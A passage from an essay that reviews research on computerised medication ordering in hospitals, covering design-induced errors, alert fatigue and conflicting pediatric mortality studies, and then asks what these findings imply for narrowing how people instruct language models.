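A later study in a children's hospital had a similar result. AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that serious errors fell but injuries from drugs did not. Dosing errors, the most common kind in children, did not fall either, even though the software had features designed to prevent them.

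### Twenty-two ways to make errors easier

In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) examined which errors order entry might encourage. They spent two years at a 750-bed teaching hospital, where they interviewed and shadowed staff, ran focus groups, and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely, some of which the survey covered.

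| Problem in the past three months | Ever | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell which patient they were ordering for | 55% | 23% |
| Unsure of a patient's drugs because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% |
| Cancelled a drug hours late because of the display | 51% | 22% |
| Saw an unintended gap in antibiotic treatment | 83% | 40% |
| Had trouble specifying a drug or ordering one off the standard list | 92% | 55% |

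(The paper's abstract says that three-quarters of the doctors had observed each risk, which doesn't match these figures.)

Doctors could easily select the wrong patient because the system listed patients alphabetically in small type, not by ward or medical team, and some screens didn't show the patient's name. A doctor who chose the wrong line would produce a complete, correctly formatted order for someone else.

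One patient's drugs could be spread across up to 20 screens, which made it hard to see what the patient was already taking. Doctors usually had to enter a new dose and cancel the old one separately, so a doctor who missed the old order could leave the patient on both.

Doctors also relied too much on the lists, even though the lists contained no persuasive text. If the pharmacy stocked a drug in 10 mg units, the screen listed 10 mg, even if patients usually needed 20 or 30. Some doctors mistook that number for a medical recommendation, and 73% had used the display to find a low dose for a drug they rarely prescribed.

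Other problems arose when work didn't fit the form. If an intern working past midnight entered an order for "tomorrow" at 7 a.m., the patient would wait an extra day. Doctors often couldn't enter an unusual scan angle or a change to a test. Drugs outside the hospital's standard list went in a separate part of the screen, and nobody noticed for six days that an order for one patient's medicine to prevent organ rejection had never reached the pharmacy.

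Staff responded with unofficial workarounds. Nurses were supposed to record each drug as they gave it, but that meant stopping to find a terminal and log on. They said they recorded up to 60% of drugs later, often at the end of a shift. Some kept insulin records on paper. Doctors who needed to know exactly when a patient had received a drug went to find the nurse, because they didn't trust the computer's times.

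Critics told amednews (2005) that Koppel and colleagues had studied a 1960s design at a single hospital that no longer used it. Carolyn Clancy of AHRQ also cautioned against generalising from one hospital and one product. Koppel and colleagues had already addressed some of this criticism, noting that the system once held as much as 60% of the market and that they had no reason to think its rivals were better. A more serious limitation is that they measured what staff reported, not harm to patients, and did not compare the system with paper ordering.

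Later evidence suggests that other systems had similar problems. Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use* describes a review of 2,522 ordering errors reported from six sites, and 51.9% of the errors were related to computerised ordering. The study itself, *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, found that misrouted orders, wrong doses and duplicates were common. The percentage doesn't show that computers are worse than paper, since a hospital that orders everything by computer will have mostly computer errors. *Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units* describes five older studies of computerised order entry. Three found fewer errors after hospitals introduced it, and two found more, probably because of preset options.

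### Warnings that doctors learn to ignore

Order entry systems can warn a doctor about a dangerous drug combination before the patient receives it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of such warnings, and 58 reported better prescribing. But most of the studies failed the review's quality criteria, and randomised trials, the stronger design, found benefits less often (eight of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). Only 11 studies reported on patients' health, and seven of those found an improvement.

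Doctors in many hospitals dismiss most software warnings. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions. Many overrides are correct, because the software warns about combinations that are safe for the particular patient. The danger is alert fatigue, in which people see so many needless warnings that they start to dismiss them all. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that can make clinicians miss the few alerts that matter. Users of coding agents seem to develop the same habit with permission prompts.

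High override rates aren't inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that doctors in Saudi Arabia accepted more than 70% of alerts. Remedies suggested in other sources include ranking alerts by severity and requiring doctors to justify overriding the most serious ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that each has worked in individual hospitals.

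A warning that doctors can't easily dismiss has its own risks. In one trial that Bell and colleagues reviewed, software all but blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The researchers ended the trial early after some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and some doctors stopped the warfarin by accident.

### Two studies of children's deaths

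Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order*, studied a children's hospital that introduced order entry throughout the building in six days. They expected fewer deaths among children transferred there from other hospitals, but the death rate in this group more than doubled. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, reported no such increase in another hospital's intensive care unit.

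| | Han and colleagues | Del Beccaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 transferred children | 2,533 children in intensive care, 284 of them transferred |
| Period compared | 13 months before, 5 after | 13 months before, 13 after |
| Death rate before | 2.80% (39 of 1,394) | 4.22% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% (36 of 548) | 3.46% |
| Difference | Significant rise | Fall that could be due to chance |

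Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors that affect survival, and the odds of death were still 3.28 times as high after the change (95% interval 1.94 to 5.55). But they compared two periods at one hospital, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, explain that doctors spent more time entering orders and less with patients. The hospital had also moved drugs from the bedside to the central pharmacy, which delayed treatment. Moving the drugs has little to do with whether a doctor fills in a form or writes by hand.

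Del Beccaro and colleagues also analyzed the first five months separately, in case early problems had later disappeared, and again found no increase in deaths. Deaths among transferred children fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, but this estimate is imprecise because the whole study included only 284 such patients. The researchers credit careful design, preparation and support for these results.

In *Impact of CPOE on Mortality Rates*, seven specialists called the two studies "almost non-comparable" and argued that results often depend more on the organisation than on the technology. That seems right, but it also means neither study can isolate the effect of the order form.

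The broader evidence is reassuring. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies and found only two that reported a significant increase in mortality, one of them by Han and colleagues. Combining 42 of the studies gave an odds ratio for death of 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99). If 40 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that is about two fewer deaths. However, electronic records include much more than order entry, and most of the studies weren't randomised.

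### Why set commands both prevent and cause errors

Software can check a dose on an order form because the dose has its own field. It would struggle to find the same number in a handwritten note, and nothing on a paper note can stop it from being sent. Fixed fields also help researchers count mistakes. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe a method that looks for orders that doctors retract and then enter again, so it can't find errors that nobody noticed.

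A field on an order form usually holds a value without the reason for it. Suppose a doctor writes, "Half the usual dose because of her kidneys: 20 mg." If the usual dose is 20 mg, a pharmacist can see that the number contradicts the explanation. If the form contains only "20 mg", the pharmacist has nothing to compare it with. Although the explanation is redundant when the number is right, it lets the pharmacist catch a wrong one. A pilot's readback is redundant in the same way, and it lets the controller catch a misheard instruction.

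Dijkstra argued for formal languages because slips would produce error messages instead of plausible nonsense. That works for a badly formed order, but not for a wrong pick from a list, because every item on the list is valid. A nurse who sees a misspelled patient name on a paper order might stop and ask, but an order made by clicking on the neighbouring patient has no misspelling to notice.

People also keep needing to say things the designer didn't foresee. Aviation planned for this by keeping the radio, so a crew with an unusual problem can call. The hospital's staff improvised with paper records and conversations in the corridor, which the software couldn't check. Removing free text from a system may therefore move those messages somewhere less safe.

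Only some of the faults that Koppel and colleagues found count against narrow interfaces. Small type, frequent crashes and scattered records would cause trouble in any system, and the researchers thought many of the problems would be easy to correct. But the inability to enter an unusual order results directly from limiting what people can say.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

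Pilots and controllers are trained professionals who use standard phrases and must repeat instructions, so radio speech was already a fairly narrow interface compared with a chatbot session, and CPDLC replaced it with a narrower one. The evidence is mainly about misunderstandings and slips. Nobody in these studies was trying to win an argument, sell a product or keep a lonely person talking, so they tell us almost nothing about manipulation or persona drift.

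The checks may not transfer to language models either. A readback is useful because a second person, who can make different mistakes, has to interpret the instruction. A language model can restate a request accurately, as Woebot's generative version usually did, and still carry it out wrongly.

On the other hand, a language model that turned a doctor's words into a completed form, as suggested for task drift, could make some of the hospital's workarounds unnecessary. But doctors would then have dozens of forms a day to approve, and might tire of reading them.

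Hospitals also have people whose job is to catch errors that the order form allows. Pharmacists in the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. Most people who use a chatbot at home have nobody to do this checking, so a form that is safe enough in a hospital might not be safe enough for them.
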